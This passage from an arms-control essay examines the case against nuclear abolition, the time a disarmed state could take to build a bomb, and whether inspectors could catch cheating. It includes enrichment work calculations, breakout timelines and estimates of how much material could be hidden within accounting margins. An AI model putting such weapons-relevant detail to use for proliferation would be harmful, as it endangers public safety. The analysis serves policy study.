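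Tertrais and Miller objected mainly to disarming under existing political conditions. Tertrais thought elimination possible even before 2045 if relations between the great powers improved lastingly, which he believed would probably require political change in Russia and China. He expected verification to be manageable by then, because states friendly enough to disarm would cooperate with inspectors. Miller conceded that abolition would become much easier if states first settled their main disputes. Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons were the only thing that had ever reliably kept the peace, had much less reason to want abolition under any conditions.

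### Do proliferators care?

Brown and Deutch argued that a state seeks the bomb because it expects to be safer with one, and that changes to the US arsenal will not directly alter that decision. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent since the mid-1980s, yet India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006. Tertrais found no sign that the cuts had affected any of these programmes, or those of Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya. Joffe and Davis attributed this to regional rivalry, since Pakistan was concerned about India and Saddam Hussein about Iran.

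Few supporters of abolition had claimed that setting an example would persuade Iran or North Korea to stop their nuclear programs, and the Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out that Nunn had expressly denied it. Supporters argue for a less direct effect, in which other countries more readily accept stricter inspections and help punish violators if they see the nuclear-armed states keeping their promises to disarm. As evidence, Sagan cited the spring of 2010, when forty-six countries came to Washington and agreed on ways to protect nuclear material, the NPT's review conference produced a final document after failing to do so in 2005, and the Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran. He gave progress in disarmament part of the credit.

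The Hudson Institute's *Tomorrow's Disarmament Debates* doubted that Washington could win cooperation through disarmament "credibility". Tertrais had found that critics of the nuclear-armed states usually answered each concession with scepticism or a further demand. Later events support these doubts, though not decisively. Washington and Moscow made the cuts that New START required by 2018, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both failed. The first broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and Russia blocked agreement at the second over text about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had seized. Any goodwill from disarmament was not enough to overcome these disputes.

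The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar challenged the claim that one country's arsenal has no effect on another's decisions. In *A Realistic Approach to Nuclear Disarmament*, he asked readers to imagine that several rival powers in Europe and Asia had nuclear weapons and the United States had none. Washington would obviously consider those arsenals in deciding whether to build its own. Joffe and Davis conceded something similar about the first five nuclear powers. The United States feared a German bomb, the Soviet Union responded to the American one, and Britain and France wanted protection from the Soviet Union.

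Zaluar and Tertrais can both be right, because a threatened state cares more about whether its enemy has nuclear weapons than about how many. Pakistan would gain little if India cut its arsenal by half, but a great deal if India had none. The reductions since the 1980s are therefore weak evidence of what complete elimination would do. Abolition could remove one of Pakistan's reasons for wanting the bomb, but Pakistan would still fear India's larger army.

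Jonathan Schell expected far more from a joint decision to disarm. He argued that if all the nuclear-armed states resolved to give up their weapons, they and the unarmed states could put moral, economic and even military pressure on the few that refused. He could not imagine Russia and China allowing Iran to build a bomb while they were planning to give up their own. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argued that North Korea would find it harder to ignore advice from China if China had just disarmed.

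Joffe and Davis answered that states weigh their own interests before they act for the common good. The world did not stop Japan in Manchuria in the 1930s, Italy in Abyssinia or the genocide in Rwanda. Schell could reply that the great powers would have a much stronger interest in stopping a new bomb if they had none themselves. Sagan agreed, since another state's few weapons matter less to a state that has thousands. But China has other reasons to protect North Korea, including fear of a collapse on its border, and these would remain even if China disarmed. The pressure Schell described would probably be stronger than any seen so far, but it would be less united than he hoped. It is also meant to help the great powers carry out their decision to disarm, yet it cannot begin until they have made that decision.

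### What allies might do

American nuclear weapons also protect allies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Wages of Nuclear Abolition* warned that without this protection, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Greece or Turkey might want their own nuclear weapons. Tertrais thought that some allies would become nervous well before arsenals reached zero, whatever assurances Washington gave them. *Rethinking the Road to Zero*, from the American think tank CSBA, argued more generally that deep American cuts could encourage other countries to arm.

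This argument is in tension with the claim that American nuclear policy has no influence on proliferation. The Federation of American Scientists noted that defenders of the arsenal often make both claims. They can reconcile the two by distinguishing allies, who rely on American weapons, from adversaries, who have other reasons to arm. But then they can no longer claim that, in general, the nuclear powers' arsenals have no effect on whether other countries want the bomb.

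South Korea shows that US allies might seek their own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might acquire them if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United States promised to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay within the NPT. The promise seems to have helped. However, Yoon said this when the United States still had thousands of warheads, so a large arsenal does not by itself reassure allies.

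The problem would be worst on the way to zero, if American weapons disappeared faster than North Korean or Chinese ones. Freedman noted that Western conventional forces could now deter most conventional attacks, but an ally without nuclear weapons would still look for a nuclear protector if it faced a nuclear threat. At zero that threat would be gone unless someone cheated. Allies would therefore want their enemies' weapons eliminated at the same time as their protector's.

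### A goal that gets in the way

Even as a distant goal, abolition could do harm if it took attention from urgent problems. Brown compared it to the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact, which outlawed war and, in his view, became an excuse for avoiding difficult action. Tertrais feared that it would distract governments from Iran and North Korea, and that states without nuclear weapons would use the failure to reach zero as a pretext for refusing stricter inspections. He also thought that good scientists and officers would not make careers in a force their government meant to abolish, and that this would lead to accidents. His main example was a 2007 flight in which an American bomber carried nuclear-armed missiles by mistake. But this happened before any recent American president had made abolition a policy, so neglect of the arsenal has other causes.

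Ken Adelman, who ran Ronald Reagan's arms control agency, wanted "real steps" instead, such as keeping Pakistan stable, securing Russian weapons and fitting every warhead with locks against unauthorised use. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Debating Nuclear Abolition* (2009) objected that his list omitted deep cuts and the test ban. In the same debate, the political scientist John Mueller dismissed both sides' sense of urgency. He considered the weapons useless and expected them to fade away if governments let them. The Center replied that weapons establishments resist change and would not shrink without orders from above.

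Nunn defended the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons by comparing it to a mountain whose summit is hidden. As the Council for a Livable World explains it, climbers have to get to a higher base camp before they can tell whether the top is within reach. Doyle supported elimination in the long term but partly agreed with the realists. He thought that debating the final stage diverted attention from measures that would make people safer now, and that states could take those measures without first agreeing on elimination.

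There is little evidence that the goal of abolition displaced such measures. The Obama administration pursued sanctions on Iran, the security of nuclear material and New START while publicly endorsing abolition. Tertrais himself favoured a test ban, an end to the production of bomb material, and cuts that would remove most American and Russian warheads. Zaluar suggested that supporters of deterrence and abolition work together to reduce each arsenal to a few hundred warheads before arguing about the rest. He also argued that the risks of abolition should be compared with those of several more decades of large arsenals and a gradual increase in the number of nuclear states, rather than with the peace of the present day.

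### Since the invasion of Ukraine

Realists now also cite Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as evidence that security promises cannot replace weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Keeping the warheads would have been difficult, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Kyiv would have needed years to gain control of the arsenal, while defying both Washington and Moscow. But Russia still invaded a country whose borders it had promised to respect, which is a discouraging precedent for any state asked to disarm in exchange for great-power promises.

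Costlow (2023), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, held Russia and China mainly responsible for the reversal of nuclear reductions. He complained that disarmament advocates still blamed all the nuclear powers equally, or singled out Russia and the United States, and said they should focus their criticism on Moscow and Beijing. Much of this is fair, since Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2010. But the United States also contributed to the decline of arms control, notably by leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

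China's nuclear buildup is mixed evidence for the realists' earlier predictions. In 2010 Tertrais warned that Beijing might try to match the United States if Washington cut its total to about 1,000 warheads. Beijing began a large expansion even though the American stockpile remained above 3,000. American restraint did not prevent the expansion, but deep American cuts could not have encouraged it, because Washington never made them.

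The expansion has changed what many realists ask for. In 2007 Brown and Deutch wanted the smallest arsenal that would deter, and expected it to be much smaller than the existing one. In October 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that its planned forces would need changes in size, composition or both. Zaluar's proposal depended on both camps wanting smaller arsenals for the time being, but many American realists no longer want them.

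## How fast a disarmed state with a civil nuclear industry could build a bomb

How long a disarmed state would take to build a bomb matters to realists, who fear a race to rearm; to supporters of virtual arsenals, who rely on the threat of such a race; and to enforcers, who would have to stop a violator before it finished its first weapon. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, asked whether disarmed states could rearm in five days, five weeks, five months or five years. Published estimates for individual countries cover almost that whole range, largely because analysts choose different start and end points for their estimates.

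### The stages of the work

Varland would have to obtain fissile material, turn it into metal and shape the metal into a core, make the weapon's other components, assemble the weapon, and load it on an aircraft or missile. Some of these stages must happen in order, because Varland can't shape a core without metal or assemble a weapon without a core. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues overlooked this in an influential 1977 study. Sagan noticed that they assumed a country could finish its weapon work, including making the plutonium metal, while it was still building the plant to extract the plutonium.

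The other components contain no nuclear material. Varland could make and test them while its enrichment plant was running, or finish them secretly years earlier. It could also practise making cores from a harmless substitute metal. The IAEA would have little chance of stopping this because, as Perkovich and Acton point out, it has very limited authority to look for weapons research that involves no nuclear material. If Varland prepared everything it could, its breakout time would be only the time it needed to get the material, shape it and assemble the weapon.

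### Enriching the uranium

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which combine the amount of uranium a plant handles with how far it changes the share of uranium-235. The calculation gives each batch a value that depends on that share, x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

A plant splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste. The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

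Work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

The IAEA's "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for a first bomb, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Suppose Varland starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and its waste contains 0.3 per cent. The uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the plant needs 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 6,067 kilograms of feed, and produces about 6,040 kilograms of waste. The values of product, waste and feed are 1.758, 5.771 and 4.869, so the work is about 49 + 34,857 − 29,540, or roughly 5,400 units.

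A plant with a capacity of 120,000 separative work units a year, roughly enough to supply one large power reactor, would take 16 days to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Varland could save most of that time by starting with uranium it had already enriched.

| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in waste | Feed needed | Work | Time at 120,000 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.3% | 6,067 kg | about 5,400 units | 16 days |
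| Reactor fuel (4.5%) | 0.711% | 655 kg | about 1,300 units | 4 days |
| 60% uranium | 4.5% | 43 kg | about 90 units | 6 hours |

Starting with reactor fuel saves so much work because enrichment has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove 844 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 per cent, but only another 148 to reach 90 per cent. The feed would not be hard to find either, because the same plant makes about 19 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium a year, and the 655 kilograms needed is less than two weeks' output.

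These times leave out the work of adapting the plant, which could take longer than the enrichment. Commercial operators connect their centrifuges to produce large amounts of uranium enriched to about 5 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, Varland would have to reconnect many of the machines or pass the uranium through the existing arrangement several times, which would waste some of the plant's capacity. It would also need equipment for handling highly enriched uranium without accidentally setting off a chain reaction. These changes could take from days to months, depending on the plant and how much the operators had prepared. The calculation also assumes that every machine works and that no gas stays behind in the pipes.

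Varland's plant serves a dozen reactors, so its capacity would be nearer 1.4 million units a year. In theory, it could turn reactor fuel into a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium in eight hours. At that scale, almost all the time needed to produce the material would be spent adapting the plant.

A skilled builder could also use less material. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimates that a 20-kiloton bomb takes 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium if its makers have little technical skill and 5 kilograms if they have a great deal. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces these figures and notes that lower significant quantities could change the expected times considerably. If a bomb took 16 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium, the 16 days in the table would fall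 to about nine and the four days to about two.

### Plutonium that is already separated

Plutonium needs no enrichment, so a country that reprocesses spent fuel has its bomb material as soon as it decides to take it.

Japan has the largest stock of separated plutonium of any state without nuclear weapons, but most of it is abroad. At the end of 2025, 34.5 of its 44.4 tonnes were in Britain and France, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), and those countries would have to agree to send it back. The 9.9 tonnes in Japan would make about 1,200 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. About 7 tonnes of that was powder and similar material at reprocessing and fuel plants, and most of the rest was in finished fuel. Another 201 tonnes was in spent fuel and would need reprocessing first.

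Japan separated no new plutonium in 2025. The Cabinet Office also reports that in June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### From material to a finished weapon

The IAEA publishes "conversion times", its estimates of how long a state would need to turn different materials into finished metal components for a bomb. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal. Oxides and other pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks, as would unused fuel containing plutonium, such as Japan's. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235 would take three to twelve months.

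These figures are for a state that already has the necessary workshops, has rehearsed with dummy components and has made and tested every non-nuclear part. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon. They are too short for a country that has prepared nothing. But the range for low-enriched uranium seems too long for a country with a large enrichment plant, which could produce the material in days once it had adapted the machines.

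Perkovich and Acton suspected that a state could beat the agency's times, noting that China made its first bomb core in a single day, though its workers had spent years preparing. A state that had designed its weapon, made the other parts and mastered core-making in advance might need only days or even hours after diverting the material. Varland would also have to find out whether its former weapon makers, or people they had trained, could still do the work.

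Suppose, with invented figures, that Varland would need 26 weeks to make the non-nuclear components, four to adapt its enrichment plant, one to enrich the uranium, three to make the core and one to assemble the weapon. Done in sequence, these steps would take 35 weeks. If Varland made the components while it adapted the plant, enriched the uranium and made the core, it would need 27. If it finished the components before adapting the plant, the remaining work would take nine weeks. If it had finished the components and used plutonium from its own store, it could skip adapting the plant and enriching uranium, and have a bomb in four weeks.

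*Steps to Weaponization*, published by FDD, an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, describes a similar sequence of work. It suggests that Iran might move its weapon-grade uranium only about two months before finishing its bombs, leaving other governments little time to intervene.

Varland would have little trouble delivering a bomb, but a country building its first might struggle. Its initial device may be too large or fragile for a missile, and making it smaller and tougher could take longer than building it did.

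### Estimates for Iran

In May 2024 the American analyst Andrea Stricker told Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, that Iran could make the uranium for one bomb in perhaps less than seven days. She thought it would need at least six more months to build a crude device, and perhaps more than a year to put a weapon on a missile. Because these estimates are for different stages of the same programme, a headline that reports only the first makes Iran look much closer to a bomb than one that reports only the last.

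Officials often give only the first figure. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), by the American think tank JINSA, quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, as saying in July 2024 that the realistic breakout time was probably one or two weeks. That estimate covers only the time needed to enrich the uranium. JINSA also treats about 16 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium as a significant quantity, well below the 27.8 kilograms that the IAEA's definition implies, so by its count the same stock is enough for more bombs. In June 2025 INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, warned that Iran could enrich enough uranium for ten bombs within days.

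The arithmetic supports the short estimates of the time needed to enrich the uranium. Fortune (2025) reported that about 42 kilograms of Iran's 60 per cent uranium was theoretically enough for one bomb. Less than 2 per cent of the enrichment work required from natural uranium would remain (see table). Even a plant with a capacity of 10,000 units of enrichment work a year could do this in about three days, though enriching enough for ten bombs would take it a month.

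Before the strikes of June 2025, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a working nuclear weapon in about three to six months, according to Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters. The damage from the strikes was disputed. Just Security's *Why War?* contrasts Donald Trump's claim of "total obliteration" with a leaked early assessment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency judged, with low confidence, that the strikes might have delayed Iran by only a few months. The agencies later estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon. In May 2026, after two months of a second war, Slattery and colleagues reported that this estimate had not changed, partly because the American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces.

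Destroying or crippling every enrichment plant known to be running added only about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, because Iran may still have its 60 per cent uranium and could enrich it further in a very small plant. A hidden hall with a capacity of 1,000 units a year, less than a hundredth of what one large reactor needs, could turn 43 kilograms of that uranium into enough material for a bomb in about a month. Starting from natural uranium, the same hall would need more than five years. Removing or destroying the stock would therefore delay Iran much more than bombing the same conventional targets again. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, told Reuters that the uranium was probably deep underground, beyond the reach of American bombs.

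Analysts also disagree about how much weapon work Iran had already done. The American agencies and the IAEA believe that it stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report*, claimed that this work was progressing steadily where inspectors could not see it. If they were right, Iran may have needed fewer months to build a device than the agencies estimated. Israel has since killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, which could have lengthened the time again. Albright told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

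### Estimates for Japan, and some much longer ones

Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, judge that Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. In 1977 Wohlstetter's group estimated that Japan would need a year, assuming it worked on several stages at once. That year included preparing and carrying out a nuclear test, which a government in a hurry might skip. Both estimates depend on how quickly an advanced industrial country could solve problems it has apparently not worked on, since neither is based on a known Japanese weapon programme.

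Other studies estimate that it would take years. In 2006 Robert Harney and his colleagues listed 196 tasks needed to turn refined uranium ore into a uranium bomb. Sagan reports their conclusion that a country would need about six and a half years to make six weapons, or five years in a crash programme. A country that already had a prototype enrichment plant when it left the NPT would still need about four years to make its first weapon.

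Harney's group based its estimates on American practice. It allowed 24 weeks to check the speed of the gun in a simple uranium bomb, 24 to build a model for testing how the weapon fitted its delivery vehicle, and 40 to complete the design. Sagan thought that a country could save much of this time if it had a stolen design or would accept a less reliable weapon, but that a less capable government might take far longer than American engineers. The estimates are probably too long for Varland, which has built nuclear weapons before and has an enrichment plant far beyond the prototype stage.

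The people who make these estimates have biases. Levite and Dalton point out that experts from nuclear-armed states may judge a foreign programme by their own country's standards of caution and reliability, which can be decades old. Scientists inside a programme may overpromise to win support, as Saddam Hussein's did. Levite and Dalton also expect a state working in secret to take longer than one that breaks out openly.

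A former nuclear power with separated plutonium or a large enrichment plant could probably build a bomb in a few months, or possibly in a few weeks if it had prepared. The estimates of several years apply mainly to countries that would have to build the plants first.

### How much time the remedies would add

Governments could lengthen these times by restricting the civil nuclear industry. Varland would choose the fastest route still open, so closing the fastest route would add only the extra time that the next fastest takes.

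Perkovich and Acton, for example, considered a ban on reprocessing because reprocessing is the hardest part of the fuel cycle to safeguard. If Varland accepted the ban and also got rid of its separated plutonium, its shortest breakout time in the earlier example would rise from four weeks to nine, because it would have to adapt its enrichment plant. If it kept the plutonium, the time would stay at four weeks.

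The ban would do more to delay a country that had no enrichment plant. It would have to build a reprocessing plant before it could use the plutonium in its spent fuel, and Wohlstetter's group allowed four years for this. A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also reviewed by Sagan, found that past programmes had taken an average of six years to reach a pilot plant and ten to produce significant quantities. But a government that wanted only a few bombs could build a much simpler plant. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated in 1977 that a small, crude one could be running within four to six months.

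Perkovich and Acton thought the world could do without reprocessing for the next few decades because it was unlikely to run short of uranium. But if nuclear power expanded greatly, a permanent ban might eventually make countries burn more fossil fuel.

Ending the use of highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel would have a similar effect. The IAEA estimates that a state with unused fuel of this kind could make metal components for a bomb in one to three weeks. Without the fuel, Varland would first have to adapt its plant and enrich uranium, which adds five weeks in the example, but only if its plutonium is gone too. For a country with a research reactor and no enrichment plant, the change could remove its only quick route to a bomb. Perkovich and Acton expected nearly all research reactors to manage on low-enriched fuel, and thought dismantling the few that could not would be a small sacrifice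 for abolition.

Warships are a harder case. British and American submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and the newest have cores that last as long as the vessel. Reactors that use low-enriched fuel are larger and noisier, and the submarines would need refuelling. France has accepted these drawbacks, and Perkovich and Acton thought that the Russian, Chinese and Indian navies could probably convert too.

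The inspection rules also have a gap for naval fuel. Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that its treaty obligations do not forbid, such as powering a submarine. No state had used this right when Perkovich and Acton wrote, but Australia and Brazil have since begun talks with the IAEA about the rules for their planned submarines. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that in November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said the country might enrich uranium to 90 per cent for propulsion. His remark was not an official decision, but it shows how a government could present weapon-grade uranium as naval fuel.

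If Varland switched its submarines to low-enriched fuel, it would have to enrich the uranium further before making a bomb. Banning naval reactors would add little to that breakout time, but it would give other states more warning, because Varland could no longer lawfully keep uranium where inspectors could not check it.

A smaller enrichment plant would add far more time. The 2015 deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of an early type, each doing roughly one separative work unit of enrichment a year. Starting from natural uranium, such a plant would need about 13 months to make a significant quantity. The deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, because a larger stock would have shortened that time. American officials said the limits together kept Iran about a year away from enough material for one bomb.

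This remedy does not suit a country with a large civil nuclear industry. A plant of 5,000 units a year could supply only about a twenty-fourth of what one large reactor needs, and Varland has twelve. A plant large enough to fuel all twelve could also make bomb material within days. Varland could avoid this only by importing most of its fuel.

### Who would own the plants

Someone would still have to make reactor fuel, and several states could own the plants together, as Britain, the Netherlands and Germany did when they set up the enrichment company Urenco. Perkovich and Acton doubted that India would dismantle its last warhead while Pakistan was still enriching uranium under purely national control. Under shared ownership, staff from different countries could watch one another, and managers could limit how many people understood the whole process. These measures would not protect every secret,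 as A. Q. Khan showed when he stole centrifuge designs while working for a Urenco contractor.

Shared ownership would also not stop the host country from sending in troops to seize a plant, a danger the Acheson–Lilienthal advisers recognised in 1946. If Varland seized a plant on its own soil that supplied even one large reactor, it could make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from reactor fuel in four days, once it had adapted the machines. Shared ownership might add some weeks if the foreign managers left and Varland's own staff did not know how to rearrange the centrifuges. The seizure would at least give the clear warning that the 1946 plan relied on.

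Putting the plant in another country would delay Varland much longer, because it would have to build a new one. The Pacific Northwest study found that centrifuge programmes took an average of eight years to reach a pilot plant and 14 to produce significant quantities. Varland's engineers had already built one enrichment plant and would probably be faster, but they might still need years.

The host country would then have the short breakout time. Perkovich and Acton saw little chance that governments would agree on which countries could be trusted as hosts. Brazil, Egypt, Iran and South Africa had already rejected binding limits on their own fuel production, and such states were unlikely to accept any rule that did not apply to everyone. Fairness would probably require the owners to put plants in several regions, and each host's neighbours would have to plan for a breakout time of weeks or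 months.

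## Whether cheating would be noticed in time

A breakout time of months protects other states only if they learn of the attempt early enough to respond. A state could cheat by holding back warheads or fissile material when it disarmed, or by disarming honestly and building a secret plant years later. A hidden stock is harder to find than a secret plant because it can sit in a storeroom without any activity that might reveal it.

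### What a state could hold back

According to the US National Academies' 2005 study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads. Detectors can pick up their radiation from at most about 100 metres away, and shielding shortens that range. Hidden warheads need maintenance, as well as guards and records that the physicist Richard Garwin thought might give them away. Plutonium in a sealed container needs much less attention, so a careful cheat might hide the material and build the warheads later.

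If inspectors can't find a hidden stock, they can try to infer it. They estimate how much material the state has ever produced, subtract what it has used up, and compare the result with what it hands over. The United States and Britain did this calculation for themselves between 1994 and 2002, and Perkovich and Acton collected the results.

| | Amount in the records | Amount found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
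| US plutonium | 102.3 tonnes | 99.5 tonnes | 2.8 tonnes missing |
| US highly enriched uranium (uranium-235 only) | 623.5 tonnes | 620.3 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes missing |
| British plutonium | 3.22 tonnes | 3.51 tonnes | 0.29 tonnes extra |
| British highly enriched uranium | 21.64 tonnes | 21.86 tonnes | 0.22 tonnes extra |

Perkovich and Acton estimate that the American shortfall is enough for around a thousand warheads. Using the IAEA's figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, it is enough for about 480. The National Academies attributed the missing plutonium to faulty measurements and records, and to wrong estimates of how much the reactors had made and how much had gone into waste. Britain's surplus is no more reassuring. It had 290 kilograms more plutonium than its records showed, enough for 36 bombs, and a less honest government could have secretly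 kept the extra material while its books balanced.

The governments that did these audits also had full access to their own secrets. Foreign inspectors would have to take more on trust, including the American plutonium used in nuclear tests, which Perkovich and Acton estimate at 3.4 tonnes at least.

Russia's records are probably worse. Perkovich and Acton cite an estimate that its stock of fissile material is uncertain by about 4 per cent, enough for around 4,000 warheads. The figure comes from a 1996 paper that drew on Project Sapphire, in which the United States removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan. One store in Kazakhstan is weak evidence about everything the Soviet Union produced. But the National Academies also assumed an error of 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium, with 2 per cent for plutonium, and calculated an uncertainty of roughly 2,000 bombs'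 worth of material for Russia and 1,400 for the United States. A former Chinese official told either Perkovich or Acton that the uncertainty in the American and Russian stocks was larger than all the fissile material China had ever made.

A cheating state could not safely hide as much material as the inspectors' margin of error. Suppose a state has 100 tonnes of material, and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tonnes with 95 per cent confidence. If the state hid 0.4 tonnes, there would be a 94 per cent chance that its declaration still fell within the inspectors' range. If it hid the full 2 tonnes, the chance would drop to 50 per cent. The National Academies therefore thought that Russia or the United States could confidently hide enough material for several hundred weapons, Britain, France or China enough for one or two dozen, and India, Pakistan or Israel enough for one or two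 at most. India and Pakistan have made much more material since 2005, so their margins of error have probably grown.

### Reading old reactors

Physical evidence can replace some of the missing paperwork. In nuclear archaeology, analysts estimate a plant's past output from the traces that production left in its structure. Many plutonium reactors contained graphite blocks with tiny impurities, such as titanium. While a reactor ran, some titanium atoms absorbed neutrons and turned into heavier isotopes. The proportions of titanium isotopes in a graphite sample show how many neutrons reached the spot it came from. With several hundred samples and a computer model of the reactor, analysts can estimate how much plutonium it ever made.

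*Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) puts the error of such methods at 1 to 5 per cent. That is impressively small for a reactor that shut down decades ago, but it can still amount to a lot of plutonium. The nine graphite reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made 67.4 tonnes, and 2 per cent of that would be enough for about 170 bombs.

Highly enriched uranium is a bigger problem. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) reports that past world production is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, or about 5,000 weapons' worth, and that there is no established forensic method to check it. The paper's experiments suggest a method based on the damage uranium slowly does to a plastic used in enrichment equipment. The researchers could measure the damage expected after a plant had made enough for a single weapon. *Towards inferring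 reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) proposes reconstructing a reactor's history from the waste left by reprocessing. Both methods work only if the evidence survives, and several states have already dismantled some of their old enrichment plants. Russia has planned to entomb its 13 graphite production reactors, which would make sampling them much harder.

### What inspectors could prove in South Africa

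South Africa's programme was small and its government cooperative, but inspectors could not account for everything. The government had melted down its bombs before it accepted inspections in September 1991. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, recalled in an interview for PNNL, an American government laboratory, that the South Africans listed the uranium as ingots in their opening inventory without mentioning where it had come from. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that the inspectors' first report, a year later, contained no hint of a weapons programme either. It did record that the uranium-235 entering the enrichment plants did not seem to match what had come out.

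After President de Klerk revealed the bombs in March 1993, inspectors checked South Africa's full account of the programme. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they went through thousands of operating records to work out how much enriched uranium the main plant could have made. They compared the plant's accounts with the bomb factory's, and checked the numbers on surviving weapon parts against logbooks. They interviewed staff, visited every site they asked to see, and watched workers plug the shafts dug for nuclear tests. Measurements of the plant's waste showed that it contained more uranium-235 than the official accounts had recorded, which helped to explain a discrepancy in the uranium accounts.

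The National Academies put the remaining uncertainty at less than 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the declared stock and roughly one bomb's worth. The inspectors could have narrowed it by testing all 600 or so waste cylinders, but the IAEA decided this would cost too much. Other gaps were permanent, because the government had destroyed most of its weapons documents and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the bomb makers received. The IAEA said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent. The agency did not list South Africa among the countries whose nuclear material was all in peaceful use until its statement for 2010.

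Governments accepted this result largely because they trusted South Africa. Perkovich and Acton credit its openness but also point out that it had just changed its political system, threatened nobody and had little reason to cheat. Kelley (2023), who worked as an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, notes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa was allowed to keep its highly enriched uranium under inspection, while the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas from Libya. He also warns that some governments may reject even a successful verification. Israel, for example, could be as open as South Africa was and still fail to convince Iran.

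### Finding a secret plant

Making new bomb material leaves many more clues than hiding old material. According to the National Academies, a reactor producing ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and satellites could detect it. The state would then have to reprocess the fuel, which releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. A 1999 IAEA study found that air samplers could detect even a small reprocessing plant from more than 100 kilometres away.

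A centrifuge plant with the same output would need about 10,000 machines, a hectare of floor space and 300 kilowatts of electricity. That much space and power is not unusual for a large commercial building. One bomb a year would take about a tenth of that, and a plant that small might release less than a gram of uranium a year. In the IAEA study, a hypothetical network of 26 sampling stations in the Middle East would probably detect reprocessing across the parts of the region where a secret plant was most likely, but it could detect centrifuges in only a tiny fraction of the region.

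Inspectors who got inside the building would very probably find traces of enriched uranium by wiping the walls and equipment. But they would need to know which building to visit and have permission to enter. The IAEA can demand a special inspection of a suspicious site, but Kelley counts only two cases, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. Surprise visits are also difficult. According to Perkovich and Acton, Iran learned that inspectors were coming before their plane had left Vienna, because the airline sent Tehran its passenger list.

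### The intelligence record

Inspectors therefore depend on others, usually national intelligence agencies, to tell them where to look. Perkovich and Acton claimed that no state, except possibly the US in the wartime Manhattan Project, had run a significant secret fuel plant without at least making a country with advanced intelligence services strongly suspicious. They added that such countries had always detected secret production before it led to weapons. The National Academies reviewed the main programmes up to 2005 and reached much the same conclusion about American intelligence.

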